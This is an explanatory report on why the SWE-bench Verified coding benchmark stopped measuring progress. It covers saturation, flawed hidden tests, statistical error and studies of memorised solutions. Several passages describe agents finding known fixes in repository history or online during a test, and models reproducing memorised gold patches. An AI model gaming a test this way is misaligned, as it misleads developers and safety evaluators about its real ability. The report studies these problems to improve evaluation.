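# Contamination and saturation in tests of coding agents, and the case for sandboxes that resemble real work

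## How coding agents are tested and how a test stops working

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and checks the result, repeating these steps until it finishes the job or runs out of budget. Developers compare coding agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring. The best-known are the SWE-bench family (SWE stands for software engineering). These benchmarks have become less useful because leading models now solve nearly every task in the standard version, SWE-bench Verified. Some of the solutions are also in the models' training data, some agents look solutions up during the test, and a fair number of the tasks reject correct work. OpenAI, which released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

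A model cannot open a file or run a program by itself. It needs a harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions, runs the tasks and records the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of an agent therefore tests the model and harness together. The research institute Epoch AI runs the SWE-bench Verified benchmark itself, and its documentation, also titled *SWE-bench Verified*, describes a fairly typical setup. The model receives a short prompt with the problem and a list of its tools. It takes one action at a time, and after each one it sees the output and a reminder of how many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) it has left. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, which at Epoch is a bare Linux container with no network connection. The transcript is the full record of what the agent wrote,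 ran and saw.

### From a GitHub issue to a score

The tasks in *SWE-bench* come from GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report a bug or ask for a feature by opening an issue. Somebody then proposes a code change, called a pull request, and a maintainer of the project decides whether to merge it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran those tests before and after each code change, and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, of which the human fix changes about 33. The best model they tried, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

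An invented task shows how the pieces fit. Suppose a small library for shared expenses contains this function, which divides a sum in cents:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    if people < 1:
        raise ValueError("need at least one person")
    return [total // people] * people
```

A user opens an issue: "`split_bill(100, 3)` gives 33, 33, 33. A cent has gone missing. The shares should add up to the total and be as even as possible." A maintainer merges a pull request that replaces the last line with two new ones:

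```python
    share, rest = divmod(total, people)
    return [share + 1] * rest + [share] * (people - rest)
```

These two lines are the gold patch, the original human fix that serves as the reference solution. The result is now 34, 33, 33. The pull request also adds a test that splits 100 cents among three people and checks that the shares add up to 100 and differ by no more than one cent. The test fails on the old code, because the shares add up to 99, and passes on the new code. The library already had other tests, including one that checks that 90 cents split among three people gives 30 each and one that checks that zero people produces an error. These regression tests passed before the fix and must still pass after it.

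The agent gets the issue and the old code, but not the gold patch or the hidden tests that will grade its work. Suppose it finds the function, reproduces the missing cent, and writes a fix that gives spare cents to the last people on the list instead of the first, so that the result is 33, 33, 34. The harness applies this change to the old code and runs both groups of tests. They all pass, so the task counts as resolved, even though the change looks nothing like the gold patch. If the agent instead rewrites the whole function and leaves out the check for zero people, it fixes the missing cent but fails a regression test. SWE-bench gives no partial credit, so the task counts as unresolved. The benchmark score is the share of tasks resolved.

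SWE-bench Verified keeps this format. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. OpenAI then picked 500 of the tasks that passed.

### Four faults

A benchmark is saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the observed ceiling (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*). If the top models cluster at a lower score, say 30%, the benchmark is only stagnant, and a better kind of model may separate the scores again. Saturation doesn't make individual scores false, but it compresses the differences between them, so a much better model can't score much higher than its rivals. Using an index they devised, Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined were highly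 or very highly saturated. Older benchmarks and those with fewer test items tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test items private made no measurable difference, but this evidence is weak because the sample included only four private benchmarks.

Training-time contamination occurs when a benchmark's tasks or solutions are in a model's training data, and it raises scores. OpenAI (2026), in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, compares it to students seeing the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not have memorised the answers, but they will do better than students who have not seen them. A model that had read a later release of the expenses library might write the `divmod` line without working anything out. The risk is high for a test made from famous public code. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*,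 note that nearly half of the benchmark's tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. Contamination may raise some models' scores more than others, so it can also change how models rank.

Run-time contamination occurs when the agent finds the known solution during the test. It also raises scores, and it can happen even if the model's training data was clean. If the sandbox holds the library's full version history, one command may show the agent the later commit that restored the missing cent. Epoch AI therefore closes the network and deletes all history after the date of the issue. The problem is harder when a test must allow web access, because agents may find the dataset or a site that hosts copies of it. Epoch AI warns in its newsletter that someone must keep updating the list of forbidden sites. Evaluators can still close the sandbox, but they can't remove a solution from a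 finished model's training.

Flawed tasks can move a score either way. The most common flaw is an overly strict hidden test, which rejects correct solutions because it requires details the task never states. If the maintainer's test had required exactly 34, 33, 33, the agent's correct answer of 33, 33, 34 would have failed. OpenAI's 2024 post describes a real case from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The issue reported that a function ignored one of its settings, but the hidden test required a deprecation warning with specific wording, which the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not see. Such tests lower scores, and so do unclear or misleading task descriptions.

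Tests that check too little raise scores because they pass incomplete fixes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the later benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, lists these low-coverage tests alongside the strict ones. The invented test above also checks too little. It tries only one bill, with one spare cent, so it would pass a fix that charges all the spare cents to the first person. If seven people split 200 cents, that fix would charge one person 32 cents and the other six 28 each, which is not "as even as possible".

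Contamination and overly strict tests also interact. A model that remembers the gold patch will produce 34, 33, 33 and pass the strict test, while a model that works out an equally good answer fails. OpenAI found evidence of this in SWE-bench Verified, where models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass its underspecified tests. Because contamination raises the total score and strict tests lower it, the total can look ordinary.

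### What a two-point lead is worth

Even a benchmark with none of these faults measures imprecisely, because its tasks are a sample of all the tasks somebody might have chosen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a large unseen pool. If a model resolves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

SE = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

On a test of 500 tasks, the standard error of an 80% score is sqrt(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. For a 95% score it is sqrt(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or about 1.0 point. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it is about 76.5% to 83.5% for a score of 80%, and about 93% to 97% for a score of 95%.

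Near the top of the scale, the standard error shrinks, but so do the gaps between models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from an independent testing company, had seven models between 95.0% and 97.0% on September 1, 2026, all in the same harness. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated. The leader had resolved 485 tasks and the seventh-place model 475, a lead of 2.0 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 1.2 points. The lead would have to exceed 2.4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

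Comparing the models task by task gives more information from the same runs. Both models attempted the same 500 problems, and a task that both fail doesn't help show which is better. The two-point lead just becomes significant if the models failed ten tasks in common, which lowers the standard error of the difference to about 0.9 points, but not if they had no failures in common. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever task-level results are available; it can't be done from leaderboard totals alone. He also warns that the plain formula can greatly understate the standard error when questions come in related groups, by a factor of three in one reading test he examined. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, so similar caution seems warranted here.

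Akhtar and colleagues build their saturation index from the same material. They divide the gap between the best and the fifth-best model by the standard error of that gap, call the result R, and take exp(−R²). A value near 1 means the gap is small relative to its error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace n, the number of tasks, with its square root when computing the error. On the Vals AI scores this gives an index of about 0.92, in their highest category. With the true n of 500, the index is near 0.17, in their second-lowest. They report that using the square root moves most benchmarks into a different category but leaves the ranking largely intact, so the index is better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated. By the simpler significance test, the top five models on Vals AI's list are statistically tied with either n.

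All of this assumes that the two models ran under the same conditions, and often they did not. Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone shifts SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. On Vals AI's list, GPT 5.5 scores 82.6% in a minimal harness and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own product. Scores also vary with hardware and by chance from run to run, as the section on Terminal-Bench describes. When two companies each use their own harness, a two-point difference between their announced scores is very weak evidence that one model is better.

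### Who relies on the scores

Companies put these numbers in their launch announcements. Laboratories also consult them when deciding whether a model is safe to release, which makes a flawed test more damaging. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified because it used SWE-bench as one of several signs of whether a model had reached the "medium" risk level for autonomy under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking catastrophic risks. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among its tests of autonomy.

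Some of the neighbouring tests in that document are meant to rule out a danger. Anthropic treats a score below a set threshold as strong evidence that the model has not reached "AI R&D-4", a capability level it associates with automating the work of a junior researcher. If the score is above the threshold, it looks more closely. On one internal suite of research tasks, the threshold was 0.6 and Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. With a margin that small, even a few broken tasks could change the result. Buyers worry about inflated scores, but the more dangerous fault in a rule-out test is excessive strictness, because it makes a capable model look harmless. OpenAI had this worry in 2024, with good reason. GPT-4o's best result rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on the cleaned version, SWE-bench Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar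 difficulty, so much of the gain probably came from removing tasks that no agent could have passed.

Forecasters use the scores to measure how fast AI is progressing. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) counted this among the measures on which progress was slower than the scenario predicted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people whose median forecast for the end of 2025 was also too high, at 88% against a result of 80.9%. Epoch's analyst found the shortfall slightly puzzling. He doubted that flawed tasks had held scores near 80%, since the estimates he knew put such tasks at only 5 to 10% of the benchmark. OpenAI's audit a little later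 found considerably more of them, so flawed tasks may explain some of what looked like slow progress.

Several of the proposed replacements use realistic sandboxes, in which the code, tools, instructions and grading are designed to resemble an agent's real work. Such a sandbox might use a company's private codebase instead of a famous public one, give the agent a vague two-line request instead of a tidy bug report like those in SWE-bench, or grade the agent on whether a maintainer would accept the change as well as whether the tests pass.

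## SWE-bench Verified: a standard test reaches its ceiling

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of coding agents from August 2024 to February 2026. OpenAI's 2024 review removed most of the unfair tasks in the original SWE-bench. Scores rose from 33% to about 81%, then leveled off. OpenAI investigated why, and on February 23, 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting the score. Within two months a new model scored 93.9%, well above what OpenAI's count of broken tasks seemed to allow.

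### The review of 2024

OpenAI assigned three developers to each task. They judged whether the issue was clear enough to work from and whether the hidden tests would reject valid solutions, rating each from 0 to 3, where 2 and 3 meant a severe fault. OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings, so a single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to remove a task. Reviewers flagged the issue description in 38.3% of the tasks and the hidden tests in 61.1%.

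After also checking for a few other faults, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks, which left about 540. It then selected as many tasks as it could that would take a developer more than an hour, and chose the rest at random until it had 500. Few tasks were that long, so the finished benchmark has only 45 of them, compared with 196 that would take less than 15 minutes.

OpenAI expected such a strict filter to discard some good tasks, but the filter also let bad ones through. The reviewers were not necessarily experts in the codebases they judged, and an unfair test is probably easy to overlook until a correct solution fails it.

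### The plateau

Scores climbed quickly from GPT-4o's 33.2% at launch. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in June 2025, put Claude 3.7 at 62.3%, or 70.2% in a custom harness. The best score then rose more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a list of published scores from the directory There's AI For That, shows Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% in early February 2026 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6% two weeks later. These three flagship models, from two companies, were within two tasks of one another.

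Some of the remaining failures came from the test setup. Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits on February 12, 2026, and key models scored significantly higher when it ran them again. Developers also did not always run the same tasks, because some would not run reliably on their machines. OpenAI based GPT-5's score on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic based Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489.

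### What the 2026 audit found

OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It ran o3, one of its reasoning models, 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault that an engineer reported.

They found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI judged that these faults made a task extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. In 49 tasks (35.5% of the 138), the hidden tests were too strict. In another 26 (18.8%), the tests checked functions that the description left out. The remaining 7 (5.1%) had assorted faults.

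OpenAI's example of an overly strict test is the task pylint-4551. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code, and it includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a codebase. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes with which programmers declare what kind of value a variable holds. Where the code had `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The maintainers' fix happened to put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports that function by name:

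```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

Suppose an agent reads the type hints correctly and draws the right diagram, but puts the new code into an existing function or calls its own function `read_type_hint`. The test file imports `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so Python stops with an import error before running any of the file's tests. The agent fails even though no test checked its diagram.

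The task sympy-18199 shows the other common fault. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, because both remainders are zero, but the function did not return it, for instance when a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. A user reported this, and the report became the task description.

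The pull request that fixed the bug also closed two other issues with the same function, and its author noted that `nthroot_mod` now supported composite moduli (non-prime values of p). The hidden tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the two problems that the description didn't mention. Adding a sentence or two to the description would have fixed either task.

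The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because o3, a strong model, repeatedly failed them. Broken tests are an obvious cause of such failures, so the rate of flawed tasks among the other 362 is almost certainly much lower. If none of those 362 is flawed, the rate for the whole benchmark is 16.4% (82 of 500 tasks). Some may have faults that didn't stop o3 from passing, or tests so weak that they accept wrong answers, but OpenAI did not audit them.

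### A ceiling of 83.6%

Without the 82 flawed tasks, 418 of the 500 remain. If no agent can pass a flawed task fairly, the highest fair score is 83.6%. The best score in February 2026 was 80.9%, or about 404 tasks, which is 97% of 418. By this estimate, the benchmark had almost no room left to measure improvement.

But models were already passing some of the flawed tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had identified as almost impossible. Suppose that it solved all 31 in one ordinary run and that they are all among the 82 flawed tasks. Since the best published score was 80.9%, GPT-5.2 would have passed at most about 373 of the 418 sound tasks and failed at least about 45. That would leave about nine percentage points to gain on sound tasks. OpenAI's claim that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world ability was therefore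 probably too sweeping. A better model could still raise its score by solving more sound tasks, but the total score could not show whether a gain came from sound tasks or flawed ones.

Scores soon went far above the line. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models reports 95% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, and by September the leader on Vals AI's list had 97.0%. The last column of the table is the number of tasks passed minus 418, which is the smallest number of flawed tasks the model can have passed, assuming it solved every sound one. Some values include half a task because Anthropic averages five attempts.

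| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Tasks passed | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 80.8% | 404 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 93.9% | 469.5 | 51.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 87.6% | 438 | 20 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 95.5% | 477.5 | 59.5 |
| Leader on Vals AI's list | September | 97.0% | 485 | 67 |

The jump in April surprised people who had assumed a ceiling. One of them, a commenter on the LessWrong post *claude mythos system card preview*, had a method for converting SWE-bench Verified scores into 50% time horizons. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When the score rose from 80.8% to 93.9%, the estimated horizon rose from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method because, without a known saturation point, the horizons "could really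 be anything".

### How a model can score above the line

A model may have memorised the fix, since every later pylint release contains `get_annotation`. OpenAI found signs of such memorisation in every frontier model it tested (see the next section). Anthropic screened its own results by having a model compare each answer with the gold patch and estimate the probability of memorisation. At the reference setting, this screen removes 8% to 15% of the tasks in each SWE-bench variant Anthropic checked, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement, though it concedes that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder tasks.

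That is decent evidence that Mythos Preview is the better model, but not that 93.9% is a fair score. The screen removes 40 to 75 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which is enough to include most of the roughly 52 flawed tasks that Mythos Preview must have passed. Nobody has published a comparison of the removed tasks with the flawed ones, so we don't know whether it does.

A model can also guess the right name. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets annotations, and pylint already had a function called `get_visibility`. A model that picks up a project's naming habits might arrive at the right name with no memory of the fix. It would have to do so reliably, since one success in five attempts adds little to the average. Even a model that passed all the sound tasks and all 49 tasks with overly strict tests would reach only 467, or 93.4%. Mythos 5 passes about ten more tasks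 than that, and the leader on Vals AI's list passes 18 more. The extra passes must come from the other 33 flawed tasks, where guessing a name seldom helps. On the SymPy task, for example, an agent would have to decide, unprompted, to make the function handle composite moduli.

The last possibility is that the audit was too severe. The engineers judged whether each task was fair, but an agent may still be able to solve an unfair task. OpenAI's selection rule allows for tasks that o3 solved in some of its 64 runs. If a careful agent could pass 30 of the 82 tasks, the ceiling would be 89.6%.

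### Epoch AI's lower estimate

Brand and Denain had reached a much milder verdict eight months before OpenAI. They took the five best submissions on the public leaderboard and found 85 tasks that none of the five had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid, or 35%. If the same rate holds for all the unsolved tasks, about 6% of the benchmark is flawed. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the five submissions solved, the figure is 10%. They estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark is flawed, which puts the ceiling between 90% and 95%.

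Epoch applied a strict standard, counting one task as invalid because the issue mentioned only negative hours while the tests also checked negative minutes. Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from which tasks each team examined. Epoch's rate of 35%, applied to OpenAI's 138 tasks, would give about 48 flawed tasks, or just under 10% of the benchmark. The other 34 tasks OpenAI counted as flawed come from its higher rejection rate. Epoch's sample was small, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 50%, but OpenAI's 59.4% is still outside that range.

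OpenAI's count seems more reliable, because at least six engineers read each task and another team checked the faults they reported. Brand and Denain also put too much weight on maintainers having merged every pull request in the benchmark. Maintainers approved the code when they merged it, but nobody asked them whether the issue described everything the tests would check. In the SymPy case it did not, although there was nothing wrong with the pull request.

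Yet the latest scores are higher than even Epoch's estimate should allow. If only 5% of the 500 tasks are flawed, a model should be able to pass at most 475, but the leader on Vals AI's list passed 485. Unless the true rate is lower, the best models are passing tasks that they shouldn't be able to pass with the information given.

A list of the 82 tasks would help settle the matter. Anyone could then score a model separately on the flawed and sound tasks, and look at how it passed the flawed ones. OpenAI released its reviewers' labels in 2024, but Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that it published none for the individual tasks in the 2026 audit. He argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including a second score on the cleaner subset where there is one.

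### After the retirement

OpenAI urged other developers to drop the benchmark too and report SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after judging in its own audit that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Anthropic continued to report SWE-bench Verified, though that row is blank for OpenAI's models in its comparison tables from April and June. Ganhotra complains that the laboratories now see enough memorisation to add footnotes to their headline numbers, but publish the numbers anyway.

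The benchmark can still be useful for models with lower scores. Ofir Press, who co-created SWE-bench, wrote on Hacker News that it was saturated at 93.9%, but that anyone below that score still had room to improve. The Chinese model Qwen 3.7 Max, for example, scored 80.4% in May 2026. Its developers could learn something from a rise to 90%, provided they checked that the gain did not come from memorization.

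Epoch AI had labelled the benchmark "Flawed" on its website by the autumn of 2026, though its documentation still gave the old estimate of the error rate. Some developers had stopped using the benchmark. The main table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), which announced a new coding model in late November, compares eight models on five benchmarks, none of which is SWE-bench Verified.

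## Three studies of whether models memorised SWE-bench

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified for two reasons, flawed tests and memorisation. Two other groups had reported signs of memorisation in 2025. It is now fairly clear that models have seen much of the benchmark, but much less clear how much this raises their scores.

A model can learn two kinds of information about a project from its training data. Suppose the expenses library from the first section appeared there many times, and the model learned that `split_bill` is in `bills.py` and that the library raises a `ValueError` for bad input. This is repository familiarity, and it would help with any issue in the library, including one reported tomorrow. If the model also learned that the maintainer restored the missing cent with `divmod`, it has task memory, which helps with that issue alone. A developer who wants an agent to work on Django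 benefits from its familiarity with the project, but its memory of a Django bug fixed in 2019 is useful only in a test.

### Naming the file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a repository and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The models could not see the code or even a list of files. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that the gold patch changes. OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified, with 76% of its answers correct.

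By the researchers' count, 27% of the Verified issues contain the path, which gives away the answer. They therefore also scored the models on the issues in which a simple filter found no file paths or import statements, and o3 still got 70%. But an issue can point to a file without naming it. The title of one Django task says that `UsernameValidator` allows a trailing newline, and the faulty file is `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`, which anyone who knows Django well could guess.

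The comparison with other tasks is therefore more informative than the 76%. Liang and colleagues drew 200 tasks from the rest of the original SWE-bench, 217 mostly newer issues from the same projects, and 245 issues from seven other popular Python projects, including pandas and NumPy. The last two columns of the table show the ten models' average results, calculated from the paper's charts.

| Tasks | o3 | Average, all issues | Average, issues with no path or import |
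|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 50.4% | 37.4% |

(The abstract gives 53% as the highest score on other projects, but the chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus.)

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised particular tasks and are also biased towards the twelve SWE-bench projects. Their averages support memorisation much better than bias. Models did no better on new issues from SWE-bench's own projects than on issues from pandas or NumPy, so they seem to have no advantage on the twelve projects. Within those projects, however, they scored about 13 points lower on new issues than on old ones, as would be expected if they had memorised the old tasks.

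Age could matter for other reasons, though, because projects move and add files, and a model may know the old layout better than the current one. The comparison could also understate memorisation. The newer issues mostly postdate the SWE-bench dataset, but not necessarily the models' training data, so the models may have seen some of them too.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, report a much larger gap. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to list all the files likely to need changes, first from the issue alone and then with a list of the repository's files. For comparison, they used 500 issues from BeetleBox, a large bug dataset, with 100 from each of five well-known projects such as Ansible and LangChain. They also used two monthly batches from SWE-rebench, which keeps collecting new GitHub issues.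 The results below are for Claude 3.5, and those for Claude 3.7 are within nine points of them.

| Tasks | Issue only: every file found | Issue only: at least one found | With file list: every file found | With file list: at least one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 65.0% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 12.2% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 17.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 87.2% |
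| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 12.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 74.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, the models were three times better on SWE-bench Verified overall, and six times better at finding the edited files without any context. Those ratios come from scores that require the model to find every edited file, which puts any benchmark whose fixes touch several files at a disadvantage. In the January batch, with the file list, the model found some but not all of the files in 44% of tasks, so at least that many fixes touched more than one file. On Verified the figure is under 8%, probably because most of its fixes are small. If one correct file is enough, the models did 1.7 times better on Verified than on BeetleBox, or 1.2 times better with the file list.

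With the file list, Claude 3.5 did slightly better on the January issues than on Verified, although the paper states that results on Verified are "always significantly better". Prathifkumar and colleagues put the models' knowledge cutoff at November 2024, so the January issues should have been new to them. Claude 3.5 could evidently locate a new bug once it knew the file names. Much of its advantage on Verified when it had only the issue therefore looks like repository familiarity, specifically knowledge of file names. The models also named a correct file for 30% to 39% of the SWE-rebench issues from the text alone, although the researchers say that finding the file from so little context should be logically impossible.

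### Reproducing the code

File names are a crude test of whether a model has memorised a task, since a model can locate a function without having memorised its fix. Liang and colleagues therefore also deleted every function that the gold patch changes and had models write them again, given the issue, the rest of the file and the names of the missing functions. The score is the share of five-token sequences in the model's code that also occur in the real fixed function.

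Suppose the real line is `share, rest = divmod(total, people)` and the model writes `share, left = divmod(total, people)`. If each word and punctuation mark is a token, the model's line has ten tokens and six overlapping five-token sequences. Three of the six contain `left` and don't match any sequence in the real line, so the overlap is 50%.

Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Its overlap fell to 28.7% on the rest of SWE-bench, 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on other projects. But most fixes change only a few lines of a function, so a model that remembers the old, buggy function will also score well. To account for this, the researchers subtracted the overlap with the buggy version, which left Claude 4 Opus with 6.2 points on Verified, the most for any model. The other 29 points or so could come from remembering code that was public long before anyone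 fixed the bug. Even the 6.2 points may partly reflect reasoning, because the model had read the issue. On the newer issues, however, most models wrote code closer to the buggy version than to the fix, which suggests that they remembered some of the older fixes.

A further test also withheld the issue, so the model saw only the code before each changed passage and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one passage of the fix exactly in 31.6% of the tasks, compared with 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.7% for o3-mini. This is better evidence that a model has memorised specific tasks, because a model that knows nothing of the bug has no particular reason to write the corrected code. However, some passages may be short enough to guess, and the paper reports this test only for Verified, so there are no results on newer code to show how often guesses succeed.

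### Asking for the fix

OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns to find out what they had memorised about each task. GPT-5 was given the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It could change its approach after each answer and write the opening words of the next answer for the other model to continue. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given too much away, and OpenAI reviewed those cases by hand.

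In the most striking example, Gemini received only the ID django-11099, yet it described the username bug and wrote a patch with the correct file, line numbers and new pattern. GPT-5.2 received the ID django-11451 and part of the issue's title, about a login function that shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It replied with the correct file, method and new check, `if username is None or password is None`.

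OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 labelled it approximate and put the check in the wrong place. Some Django sites use another field, such as an email address, as the username. The real fix looks for a value in that field first and stops the login attempt only if it finds none. GPT-5.2's patch runs the check before looking in that field, so it would reject logins that worked before the patch, where the email address arrives under its own field name.

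The Claude example is weaker evidence that a model memorised the task. When asked about astropy-13236, a task from the astronomy library Astropy, Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But those lines were in the public code before the fix, and the gold patch deletes them. GPT-5's question had also included the purpose of the change, which was to stop an automatic conversion. Opus 4.5 had clearly memorised part of Astropy, but it could have given this answer without seeing the fix.

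In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) later gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of all three issues, each in five separate sessions. For each of the two Django tasks, the model produced the same patch every time, in under six seconds and with no visible reasoning. For the Astropy task, it reasoned at length and wrote different patches. Song takes the identical answers as proof of recall, but the model could also have repeated itself because the answer was short and obvious. According to Gemini's recitation of django-11099, the issue itself proposes the new pattern. Claude's patches did apply cleanly even though it was not shown the repository, so it must have known the surrounding code well.

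OpenAI did not publish how many tasks produced strong cases. It also ran the probe on SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, where cases were rarer and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. This fits with models having memorised Verified, although SWE-bench Pro's fixes are also longer, which makes them harder to reproduce from memory.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a different set of models recalled SWE-bench Verified tasks. Human experts revealed each issue a piece at a time and checked whether the model supplied details it had not yet received. Each model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

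### How many points memory adds

Recall changes a score only when the model would otherwise have failed. This seems to have happened with django-14725, one of the nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. The hidden tests require an `edit_only` parameter, which lets a form edit existing records but not create new ones. The task description does not specify a parameter of that name. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and that the code it was given might be older. It had apparently learned this from Django's release notes.

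In other cases recall does not change the outcome. Anthropic describes a task in which Claude Mythos Preview built and tested its own solution, then seemed to remember the reference patch and reproduced its helper functions. *SaltBench* (2026), a study of methods for checking AI-written software, ran Claude Sonnet 5 on 15 Verified tasks. The agent ran out of steps on two of them, even though it had remembered part of the real fix and written lines of it before it could have read them anywhere.

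So a model's score can rise by less than the share of tasks it has memorised. If it has memorised the fixes to 100 of 500 tasks but could have solved 80 of those anyway, memory adds at most 20 tasks, or four points. To measure the gain, a developer would train the same model twice, once with the tasks and their fixes and once without, and compare the scores. Outsiders can't do that, and it would be expensive even for a large laboratory. Researchers have instead tried to make the old tasks unfamiliar.

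Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories by rewording the issues, renaming files, classes and functions throughout, shuffling definitions, and rewriting the code around the bug without changing what it does. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The bug and the tests stayed the same. GPT 5.1's score fell from 44.6% to 36.2%, GPT-5.4-mini's from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost the most, 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

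These losses of 6 to 14 points reflect both memory of the tasks and familiarity with the repositories, and familiarity seems to account for most of them. Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewriting the code near the bug, which should interfere most with a remembered patch, lowered them by 1.2 to 2.8 points. In one Django task, the agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 when the code was disguised, and then submitted the same patch.

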